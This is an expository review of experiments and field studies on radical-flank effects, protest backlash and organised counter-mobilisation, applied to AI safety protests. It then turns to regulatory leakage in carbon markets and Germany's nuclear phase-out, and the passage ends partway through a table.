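Protesters who block the entrance of an AI company usually want the public to demand stricter rules. If the blockade turns people against those rules, it could benefit the companies they would have constrained most. Psychologists and sociologists have studied this possibility in experiments, mainly on climate and animal-rights protests. Participants typically read a short account of an activist group and answer questions about it. The researchers assign different accounts at random, so they can attribute differences in the answers to what people read.

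Cause and effect are harder to separate in studies of real movements. As Simpson, Willer and Feinberg point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is winning all the attention. An observer might then wrongly conclude that the radicals caused the moderates' success.

### Contrast and guilt by association

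Radical activists could raise or lower support for moderates in the same movement, which is known as the radical flank effect. Moderates may benefit from the contrast, because a group that lobbies politicians and circulates petitions can look sensible next to one that smashes windows. But the public may instead judge the whole movement by its most extreme members, which would reduce support for the moderates.

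Both predictions depend on identification, the feeling of being similar to a group's members. Most people see themselves as reasonable, so they identify more readily with activists who seem reasonable, and they tend to support groups they identify with.

A group can be radical in its demands, its tactics or both. For example, campaigners who hold authorised marches for a permanent ban on advanced AI are radical only in their demand. Vandalising an office to make a company publish its safety tests is a radical tactic in support of a moderate demand.

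### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson and colleagues varied tactics and demands separately in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. The first, with 1,116 people, concerned animal rights. Participants read one of several descriptions of an activist group, and then all read the same description of a moderate group. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. It either held peaceful marches, or it blocked traffic, poured blood on meat delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

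The second experiment, with 1,656 people, repeated the design with climate groups. The radical demand was an end to all fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics. Its average rating rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal-rights experiment, and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. This means that if one participant who had read about radical tactics and one who had not were picked at random, the first would rate the moderates higher about 54% of the time.

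Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. The table gives the moderates' average rating for each combination.

| The other group's tactics and demands | Moderate animal-rights group (7-point scale) | Moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demands | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demands | 5.32 | 73.52 |
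| Moderate tactics, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.80 |

In the animal-rights experiment, radical tactics raised the moderates' rating by 0.42 points when the group using them had moderate demands, but by only 0.05 when its demands were radical too. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.064), and the pattern was weaker in the climate experiment. If the pattern is real, moderates benefit most from radicals who share their aims and differ only in tactics. That would limit the benefit in practice, since groups with radical tactics usually have radical demands.

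Participants' other answers fit the contrast explanation. After reading about radical tactics, they saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. The climate experiment also gives slight evidence of guilt by association. Part of the moderates' gain came from participants believing that other people supported the moderates, and when the researchers controlled for that belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative. This breakdown is only suggestive, because the researchers measured the belief but did not vary it.

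In the animal-rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times as much as they increased support for the moderates.

Every participant read about two groups, so these experiments compare support for the moderates when the other group was radical with support when it was also moderate. They do not show how much support the moderates would have received if participants had read about them alone. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading the two descriptions in quick succession may also have encouraged participants to contrast the groups.

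### Different results in Britain and the United States

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, used a similar method but added a version in which both groups were violent, to check whether radicals look worse next to moderates than next to other radicals. They defined support as willingness to join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts.

Their British study had 485 participants, who read about a fictional university that had cut the sustainable food at its events. A group called PlanetVeg held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. A second group, SuperGreens, either protested peacefully too or turned violent, harassing people who ignored its petition and injuring a security guard at a demonstration. Support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 on a seven-point scale when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful, a difference of 0.50 standard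 deviations. Support for SuperGreens was 1.5 points lower when it was violent than when it was peaceful. A violent SuperGreens had slightly less support when PlanetVeg was peaceful than in a version where both groups were violent, but that difference was not significant.

The American study had 455 participants and concerned two groups that wanted to ban fracking in a US county. The violent group's demonstration turned into a riot, and its members vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. This time the moderates gained only 0.16 standard deviations of support, which was not statistically significant. However, support for the violent group was 0.54 standard deviations lower when it was paired with a peaceful group than when it was paired with another violent one.

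Dasch and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The American article said that the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, which may have linked them in readers' minds. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest gain. The moderates gained significantly among participants who sympathised with environmental causes. But the test of whether sympathisers reacted differently from other people was not significant (p = 0.107), so the study does not establish that sympathy affected the response.

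The American estimate of 0.16 is close to the gains of 0.14 in the larger experiments by Simpson and colleagues, so the British result is the unusual one. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in support for PlanetVeg. With so few participants, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.4, so the result is hard to reconcile with a gain of 0.50 but is consistent with one of 0.14. Kane also notes that the sample had fewer women and conservatives than the original, and that some participants may not have read the articles carefully.

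### When moderates distance themselves from radicals

*They're going too far* tests how moderate groups' responses to radicals affect support for the moderates. The experiment included 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists, in a sample representative by age, gender and region. The researchers preregistered it, recording their plans in advance. The presence of a radical climate group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, and not when they endorsed those actions. Respondents saw moderates who kept their distance as less radical and identified with them more.

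In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the moderates gained support without commenting on the radicals. Silence may be enough when people read separate descriptions of two groups and nobody tries to connect them. In a real dispute, opponents of a movement may insist that its moderates and radicals are the same people. Simpson and colleagues expect that if the public believed this, the moderates would gain less support and could even lose some. Moderates would then have more reason to distance themselves openly from the radicals.

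### Support for the cause

A moderate group can become more popular while the policy it wants becomes less popular. Opinion backlash is a fall in public support for a cause, caused by action on its behalf.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protests that people consider harmful to others or highly disruptive, such as vandalism and highway blockades. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a psychology website. In all six, participants supported a movement less when it used such tactics. In five, they also supported its central cause less.

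People reacted in much the same way whatever their politics. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Nittle, 2021), an article for Stanford's business school, describes how conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals reacted similarly to protesters who blocked the road to a Trump campaign event. In the later experiments, Feinberg and colleagues traced this loss of support to moral judgement. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, and so identified with it less.

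Activists may not expect this reaction. Nittle reports that the same researchers surveyed 121 activists in a pilot study. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they believed it would increase popular support.

In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, Fuller and colleagues (2025) tested for a radical flank effect and opinion backlash in a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants either read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies, and these reductions were larger for more extreme protests. Fuller and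 colleagues found no evidence that people became more supportive of a moderate climate group.

Several other experiments detected no harm to the cause. Radical tactics did not lower support for eating less meat in Simpson and colleagues' first experiment or for climate policy in their second. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK. Blockades and spray-painting damaged the activists' standing, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) likewise found that the public disliked obstructive climate protests but that support for the activists' goals did not change significantly.

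Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. An experiment with about 500 people can easily miss an effect as small as 0.14 standard deviations, while one with 8,000 has a good chance of detecting it. The results that show no significant harm therefore make a large opinion backlash unlikely, at least for climate policy, but do not rule out a small one.

### How the results fit together

The table shows how extreme tactics affected support for the group that used them, for a moderate group in the same movement, and for the cause.

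| Experiment | Group using extreme tactics | Moderate group | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, both experiments | Fell | Rose slightly | No fall found |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK | Fell | Rose | Not reported |
| Dasch and colleagues, US | Fell | No significant change | Not reported |
| Kane | Not reported | No significant change | Not reported |
| *They're going too far* | Not reported | Rose if it distanced itself | Not reported |
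| Feinberg and colleagues | Fell | Not reported | Fell in five of six experiments |
| Fuller and colleagues | Fell | No rise found | Fell |
| Nylund, in Anthropocene Magazine | Fell | Not reported | No fall found |

Extreme tactics reliably make the group that uses them less popular. Moderates usually gain a little support or see no detectable change, and none of these experiments found a significant loss for them. The evidence is mixed on how extreme tactics affect support for the cause itself.

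These results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Someone who reads about a blockade may think better of the campaigners who stayed out of it but become less enthusiastic about the policy both groups want. A moderate organisation that tracked only its own popularity would not notice the drop in enthusiasm for the policy.

A systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025) is less reassuring for moderates. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a summary from the University of Hamburg, the review found that radicals usually either strengthen or weaken moderate groups. A negative effect seems more likely when violence is involved. Yet in several of the experiments above, the radicals were violent and the moderates did not lose support. This may be because politicians and newspapers can blame moderates for the violence in real disputes, whereas nobody did so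 in the experiments' invented stories.

### From survey answers to politics

Most of these experiments used fictional groups, so they measured first impressions. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) observe in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* that studies reporting negative effects have mostly used fictional groups, while those reporting neutral or positive effects have more often looked at real ones. People who hear about the same activists for months may get used to them.

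The news source also matters. In an experiment described in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Attitudes*, real BBC coverage of a disruptive environmental protest increased support for activism, while *Daily Mail* coverage reduced it. An experiment that uses a single neutral account of a protest cannot detect this difference.

Many of the participants came from online panels of people who answer surveys for pay. Simpson and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents, and found that party made no difference to the flank effect. Even in a politically balanced sample, people who are paid to read a description probably read it more closely than someone who glances at a headline.

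Participants usually answered straight after reading, and the effects may fade. Mayrhofer and colleagues examined 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about the climate groups Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations, and Last Generation, which was more radical and blocked roads. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at a left-leaning newspaper and fell by 5% at a right-leaning one. Neither change lasted. Over longer periods, support for Fridays for Future among left-leaning commenters rose less after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future itself. The study is observational, and people who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, but it suggests that an average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions.

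Attitudes can also change without policy changing. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) distinguishes four ways a protest can be counterproductive: it can turn public opinion against the movement, turn it against the movement's demand, lead governments to repress protest, or lead them to weaken the policy the protesters want. The experiments cover only the effects on public opinion. A government might pass a popular law despite disliking the protesters, or drop one because of lobbying that the public never notices.

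None of these experiments concerned AI, or groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI that campaign to halt its development. Climate change and animal rights are familiar causes with recognisable movements. In AI, the moderates include safety researchers who work for the companies that radicals protest against, so the public may not see moderates and radicals as one movement. Simpson and colleagues think flank effects depend on which groups people place in the same category, so both contrast and guilt by association could be weaker for AI.

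### What would help less cautious AI developers

A protest that makes its own group unpopular would help less cautious developers, and so make AI more dangerous, only if it also weakened support for something that restrains them, such as a proposed law or the organisations promoting it. The closest result in these experiments is the drop in support for climate policy that Fuller and colleagues found. A similar drop in support for AI policy would also have to be large enough to influence legislators and last until they decided.

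How a bill's defeat affects risk also depends on what the bill would have required. If it required safety tests that careful developers already run, those developers may keep testing after a backlash defeats it, and the defeat mainly benefits companies that would have had to start. If the bill would have slowed only the most careful company, its defeat could reduce risk.

A measured fall in support is not enough to conclude that a protest backfired, because the attention it attracts may outweigh the loss. In an invented example, a legislature has a 20% chance of taking up a safety bill and, if it does, a 50% chance of passing it, so the overall chance is 10%. If a disruptive protest raises the chance of taking up the bill to 30% but lowers the chance of passing it to 40%, the overall chance rises to 12%. If the protest raises the chance of taking up the bill only to 22%, and the chance of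 passing it still falls to 40%, the overall chance falls to 8.8%.

Contrast could also work against less cautious developers. If a blockade made officials more willing to listen to moderate safety groups, it could lead to stricter rules even if the public disapproved of it. An experiment could test part of this by showing a representative sample of people real coverage of an AI protest and asking them, several months later, about a specific bill and the organisations for and against it. Only real campaigns can show whether legislators respond to such opinions.

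## Field evidence on protest, backlash and organised opposition

Studies of real campaigns can measure outcomes that a questionnaire cannot, such as donations, votes and laws. But researchers cannot assign a riot or a court ruling at random, so they need another way to estimate what would have happened without it. Some studies do this much better than others.

### Donations to moderate civil rights groups

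The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 study of the funding of US civil rights organisations. He later expanded the study into a book, which Morgan (1990) reviewed in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. Haines ranked seven organisations from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. He then traced the money each received between 1952 and 1970 from outside sources such as churches, foundations, companies and government.

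The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957. After 1965, income fell at the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and at the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical group. Haines concluded that the rise of radicals encouraged white donors to support moderates. If so, money moved towards the more cautious groups, contrary to the fear that radicals damage a cause.

The evidence is thin. Haines had to estimate 46% of the income figures or leave them blank, and he had no income data for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, two groups important to his argument. Donors also had other reasons to give. Between 1965 and 1970, the Ford Foundation raised its grants relating to African Americans from 2.5% to 40% of its domestic programme spending, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The foundation had new leaders in those years, who might have changed its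 priorities even without radical groups.

More money does not always bring more progress either. *The Price of Civil Rights* links a major shift in the agenda of the NAACP, one of the moderate groups, to the influence of its biggest funder.

### Before and after a motorway blockade

Just Stop Oil was a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In November 2022, its members spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, knew about the plan in advance and commissioned surveys from the polling company YouGov. YouGov questioned 1,741 people three days before the blockade began and reached 1,415 of them again in the week after it ended.

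Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no control group because news of the blockade reached nearly the whole country. The United Nations climate summit COP27 also took place during those two weeks. Support for climate policies rose too, which Social Change Lab attributes mainly to the summit.

To separate the two events, the researchers looked at how much each person's awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown. People whose awareness grew more tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007), but not of climate policies. If news about the summit had caused the whole pattern, support for climate policies should also have grown with awareness. This argument is reasonable, but people who followed more environmental news that fortnight could have learned more about both groups. The survey also asked about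 the two groups together, which may have made them seem more different.

Even if the relationship is causal, it is weak. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, or a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support, so the rest must have come from something else. The study later appeared in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

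The survey also contains a hint of polarisation. Among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil were less supportive of climate policies, while among people who felt a strong connection, those who knew more were more supportive. But this may be because people with strong views on climate change notice climate protesters more. When the researchers looked at changes over the fortnight, which avoids much of this problem, the pattern was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14).

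### Armed groups alongside peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, studied a much more extreme kind of radical flank. They compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. In 48 of the countries, an armed group was fighting at the same time, either within the movement or outside it.

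| Armed group | Campaigns | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Separate from the movement | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| Part of the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |

Campaigns without an armed group succeeded more often, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.14). The result remained inconclusive when Chenoweth and Schock controlled for factors such as democracy, population and the strength of the state. All their estimates linked armed groups to a lower chance of success. The study covered so few campaigns that it could easily have missed a moderate harmful effect.

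Turnout differed more clearly. In countries of equal population, campaigns with an armed group drew about 50,000 people at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed. Armed groups may keep people at home by making protest more dangerous. Activists may also take up arms because few people are joining the peaceful campaign.

Chenoweth and Schock therefore looked closely at four campaigns in which low turnout could not have caused the violence, because the fighting began before the campaign or while turnout was at its peak. Armed groups did considerable harm to the failed campaigns in Burma in 1988 and South Africa in the 1950s. In the successful campaigns in the Philippines and South Africa in the 1980s and 1990s, armed groups both helped and hurt. In a later review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023), Chenoweth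 concludes that organised armed violence appears to reduce a peaceful movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence are less clear.

### How protests in the 1960s affected votes

The best evidence on unarmed violence comes from the United States. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, estimated how Black-led protests affected the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He used the Democratic vote share as his main outcome because the Democrats were by then more closely aligned with civil rights than the Republicans.

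Wasow first compared each county with itself across elections, which removes the influence of anything about a county that stays the same, such as its location. He counted a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles during the two years before the election. In mostly white counties, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

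This method cannot rule out causes that change over time. Rising racial tension in a city, for example, might lead both to riots and to more Republican votes. Wasow therefore also used rainfall. After Martin Luther King's assassination on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out across the country. Fewer people protest in the rain, and rainfall doesn't depend on local politics, so it affects which places have riots somewhat as a random draw would.

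He used rainfall in the week after the assassination to predict which counties would be near violence, then compared how the counties voted in November. He estimated that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90% white. Ordinary comparisons of counties near and far from the April violence gave a smaller loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

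The rainfall method works only if rain that week influenced the November vote solely through its effect on the protests. Wasow checked this with rainfall from earlier and later in April, when there were few or no protests, and found no significant relationship with the vote.

The Republican Richard Nixon narrowly won the 1968 election after campaigning on "law and order". Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April violence, assuming that the violence had reduced the Democratic vote share by about two percentage points in the affected counties. The Democrat Hubert Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations. These estimates cover only the extra effect of living near a riot. Americans everywhere also saw the riots on television, but a comparison between counties cannot detect an effect that was the same in all of them.

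Newspaper coverage probably explains part of the difference between the effects of violent and nonviolent protest. When police attacked peaceful marchers, reporters still tended to write about rights. When protesters were violent, reporters wrote about riots and disorder, even if the police had shown restraint. In polls, the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, during a wave of nonviolent protest. Concern about crime and riots reached about 41% in August 1967.

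Wasow's study is the strongest evidence in this section that protest can help a movement's opponents win power, but it may not apply to protest on a smaller scale. More than 750 Black-led protests turned violent in the period he studied, and he accepts that if there had been only a handful, they might have had a different effect or none. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Daniela Blei, for a magazine article about the study, that racial politics has changed a great deal since then and that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. In *Weather to protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios also used rainfall to study the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, and found that the protests increased the Democratic vote in the counties where they took place.

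### Court victories and public opinion

Protest might turn the public against a cause, and the scholars Gerald Rosenberg and Michael Klarman have argued that winning in court can too. In their account, a ruling angers its opponents, who then elect politicians who block further progress. If this is right, campaigners would sometimes do better to wait. A similar worry applies to any safety rule that goes further than the public wants.

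Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, list several studies that support the argument. For example, fewer Americans told pollsters that gay relationships should be legal after two Supreme Court cases, *Bowers v. Hardwick* and *Lawrence v. Texas*. But the court ruled against gay rights in *Bowers*, so the fall after that case cannot have been a reaction to a victory.

The same researchers had tested the argument directly in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015), which defines backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion in response to an event that threatens the status quo. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) describes their experiment, in which 2,402 people recruited online each read one of four invented news stories. The stories were about a state court legalising same-sex marriage, a state legislature doing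 so, a gay pride parade and, for comparison, gun control. None of the stories about gay rights made people less supportive of same-sex marriage or colder towards gay people. This was also true of evangelical Christians, whom the researchers had expected to be among the most likely to react badly.

An invented story may be too mild to provoke anyone, so the researchers also used a real event. In June 2013, the Supreme Court issued two rulings that favoured same-sex marriage, and newspapers and television covered them heavily. Over the next few days, the researchers asked a new group of people the same questions. Opinion was no more hostile than before the rulings.

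These results are good evidence against a large and immediate backlash. They are weaker evidence against a small one, which would not meet the researchers' definition but could still decide a close vote. Surveys taken within days of a ruling would also miss a reaction that took months to build.

### When organised opponents react

Iowa's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in April 2009. In November 2010, voters removed three of its judges in a retention election, which decides whether judges stay in office. No Iowa Supreme Court judge had lost such a vote in the 48 years the state had held them. The public had not turned against same-sex marriage, although newspapers called the vote a backlash. One survey that questioned people before and after the ruling found that support rose from 26.8% to 28.7%, and by March 2011 it had reached about 36%.

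Bishin and colleagues argue that a small group of organised opponents defeated the judges. A politician who had lost the Republican primary for governor launched the campaign 16 months after the ruling. The researchers compared the campaign's funding with that of two candidates who challenged incumbents in Iowa that year.

| Campaign | Contributions | Average contribution | Share of money from outside Iowa |
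|---|---|---|---|
| Against the three judges | 6 | About $165,000 | 99% |
| Democratic candidate for the Senate | 1,623 | $2,251 | 40% |
| Republican candidate for governor | 13,995 | $630 | 24% |

National organisations and wealthy donors paid for the campaign. Many ordinary Iowans would probably have given small amounts if the ruling had angered them. Pastors and advertisements urged religious conservatives to turn over their ballot papers, because the vote on the judges was on the back. About 405,000 people who voted for governor in 2002 skipped the vote on one of the three judges, compared with about 149,000 in 2010. Participation in the vote on the judges rose most in counties with many evangelicals.

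This is counter-mobilisation, meaning organised opposition that a measure or movement provokes, and it can happen without anyone changing their mind. Only about 27% of Iowans agreed with the ruling when the court made it, so the organisers had plenty of existing opponents to call on, and the judges refused to campaign in their own defence. The six contributions could pay for advertisements and show who organised the opposition, but they do not show that it was artificial, since about 54% of those who voted on the judges voted to remove them.

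The campaign removed three judges from office, but there is little sign that it left the cause worse off than if the court had never ruled. In 2012, opponents tried to remove a fourth Iowa judge and failed, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. In *Grassroots America supports LBGTQ rights even when leaders do not*, the same team examined other disputes over gay and transgender rights and again concluded that leaders, rather than the public, drove the opposition. Most of these tests come from one group of researchers and concern one issue on which public opinion was moving steadily in the movement's favour. Organised opponents might do more lasting damage to a cause that lacks that advantage.

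Just Stop Oil provoked a similar reaction from politicians. Berglund and colleagues found that concern about climate change in Britain barely changed during the group's three years of protest. The Conservative government still cited the group when it defended new oil and gas licences, and the energy secretary called the opposition Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil". Between May and July 2023, public opinion turned against a ban on new licences, mainly because Conservative voters changed their minds.

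The protests probably did not cause that change directly. In a small survey that July, only 17 of 250 people could say roughly what Just Stop Oil was demanding. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security are a more likely cause. By February 2025, more people again supported a ban than opposed it. The following month, Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests because its demand for a ban had been met.

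Politicians also used Just Stop Oil to justify harsher protest laws. Many people had wanted stricter policing before the group existed, so it was not the only cause, but it may have made harsh penalties more acceptable. In a 2023 survey, only 29% of people supported prison for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road. In a 2024 survey, a majority approved of the actual sentences given to Just Stop Oil members, some of which were four to five years.

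Opinion polls missed most of what happened in Iowa and much of what happened in Britain. To judge whether an AI safety measure has provoked its opponents, researchers also need to look at new laws, lobbying and donations, including the AI industry's campaign spending.

### Where field studies and experiments agree

The Just Stop Oil survey fits the experiments fairly well. Only 16% of the British public had a favourable view of the group, while Friends of the Earth gained a little support. Simpson and colleagues found the same combination. The survey detected no fall in support for climate policy, but its estimate was slightly negative and does not rule out a modest fall like the one in the large French experiment.

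Experiments and field studies give conflicting results on the effects of violence. In several experiments, moderates gained a little support when other activists were violent. In the field studies, violent protest moved votes to the Republicans in 1968, and peaceful campaigns drew fewer people when armed groups were active alongside them. One reason may be that marching in a country with an armed conflict can be dangerous, while giving a moderate group a higher rating carries no risk. Another may be that participants in an experiment read one calm description, while voters in 1968 had seen months of frightening headlines and heard a candidate promise to restore order.

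Where the two kinds of study disagree about political consequences, Wasow's results deserve more weight, because he measured actual votes and had a credible substitute for random assignment. The experiments are more reliable for the effect of a blockade or a court ruling on opinion alone. Haines's funding figures are the weakest evidence, since they cannot separate the influence of radicals from everything else that changed in the 1960s.

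### Why radicals appear when they do

Field studies of radical groups can be biased in either direction because the conditions that produce radicals can also affect how well a movement does. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, found that the range of goals and tactics among Black civil rights groups depended largely on how many organisations and protests the movement had and how much money. A movement that is growing in all these ways is likely to produce some radicals, and its moderates are likely to raise more money whether or not the radicals help. A researcher using Haines's method would attribute the moderates' extra money to the radicals. If activists instead turn to violence because peaceful methods are failing, a researcher may wrongly blame the violence for the failure.

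Random assignment solves this problem within an experiment, but the problem returns when researchers apply the results to real movements. In an experiment, researchers estimate the effect of adding radicals to an invented movement at a time they choose. Real radicals tend to emerge when a cause is rising quickly or has stalled, and the public may respond differently at those times.

AI protests raise the same difficulty. If public concern about AI is already growing when activists blockade a laboratory, moderate safety groups may gain members and donations afterwards even if the blockade had no effect. A before-and-after survey would give better evidence of the protest's effect if it also compared people who had seen a lot of coverage of the protest with similar people who had seen little.

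## How much activity moves when other industries are restricted

Restrictions can move work elsewhere as well as change opinion. Economists have tracked this in other industries, using records of what factories, power stations and laboratories produced and where. Two of the cases below, carbon emissions and German nuclear power, have detailed estimates. The other two, US stem cell research and satellite exports, are closer to AI in some ways, but their data are clearer about what the United States lost than about where it went.

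### Carbon leakage

When one country makes it expensive to emit carbon dioxide, factories elsewhere may win customers from that country's factories and emit more. Economists call this carbon leakage. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home.

The leakage rate measures carbon rather than goods, so it already accounts for foreign factories being dirtier. If a country stops making 100 tonnes of steel, and foreign plants that emit twice as much per tonne make 40 of those tonnes instead, 40% of the steel production has moved but leakage is 80%. A climate policy increases total emissions if leakage exceeds 100%.

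The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited emissions from industrialised countries but not from developing ones, such as China and India. Most computer simulations of the treaty predicted leakage of 5% to 40%, though one put it as high as 130%. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) used trade data to study what actually happened. They calculated the emissions from producing goods traded between 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007, including emissions from the electricity and materials used to make them. They then compared pairs of countries as their commitments changed, controlling for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year.

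Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto targets led countries to import about 8% more carbon, counted as the emissions from making the imported goods, from countries without targets. Those imports also became about 3% more carbon-intensive. The effect was largest in industries such as basic metals and paper. But they found an increase of only 2% with a second statistical method, and the 8% estimate fell to 3% when they left out China and the former communist countries.

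China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just as many countries were ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. The Swedish government agency Tillväxtanalys thinks China's entry was probably the decisive reason emission-intensive production shifted towards developing countries, since the shift began before the protocol took effect in 2005.

Converting the 8% rise in imported carbon into a leakage rate also requires knowing how much the importing countries cut at home. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, a companion study by the same economists, estimated both. It used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto targets, so as to separate the treaty's effect from countries' other reasons for joining it. The study found that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions by about 7%, but it found no reduction in carbon footprints, which count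 the emissions behind everything a country consumes. Taken literally, this means that imports cancelled the whole saving and leakage was near 100%. However, the study may have failed to detect a real fall in footprints, and countries that join international courts may differ from others in ways that affect trade.

Research on the European Union's carbon market points the other way. The market requires power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied 1,122 multinationals between 2007 and 2014, of which 261 owned sites that needed permits. Multinationals can shift production more easily than most companies because they already operate in several countries. If the 261 had done so in response to the scheme, the European share of their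 emissions should have fallen faster than at the companies outside it.

Regulated companies cut their European emissions by roughly 9%, and their emissions outside Europe did not rise significantly. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that leakage, meaning emissions that moved outside Europe, could have accounted for at most 14.4% of the European cuts. That ceiling depends on the method. Dividing their estimates of the rise outside Europe by their estimates of the fall within it gives between 6% and 21%, depending on which companies the sample includes, though none of the rises is statistically distinguishable from zero.

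The two sets of results partly measure different things. A study of trade can detect a European builder switching from a German steelmaker to a Chinese one, but a study of emissions within multinationals cannot, because production moves to a different company.

The carbon market also put little pressure on industry in those years. The price of a permit fell from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013, and governments gave free permits to industries they thought likely to leave. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026), attributes the limited evidence of leakage to low prices and protections such as free permits, and notes that some recent studies find a higher risk at higher prices. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, an OECD paper on aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries, estimates leakage at about 13% of the emissions cut.

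All of these estimates except the footprint study's are far below 100%. Climate policies probably lost some of their benefit to leakage, but there is little evidence that they increased global emissions.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors is the clearest case of a safety measure that increased harm. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government took eight reactors offline almost immediately. It then decided to close all seventeen by 2022, and ten had shut by the end of 2017.

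*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates what would have happened if those ten had stayed open. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on power plants' hourly output, electricity demand, fuel prices and weather, to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. The case suits this method because the government acted in response to an accident and public protest, rather than to changes in the German electricity market.

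The closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. The table shows what replaced it and how many people died from the extra air pollution in Germany.

| Replacement | Extra electricity per year (terawatt-hours) | Share of lost nuclear output | Extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 28.5 | 54% | 905 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 6.1 | 11% | 155 |
| Gas | 8.3 | 16% | 73 |
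| Oil | 0.4 | 1% | 9 |
| Net imports | 10.2 | 19% | Not estimated |

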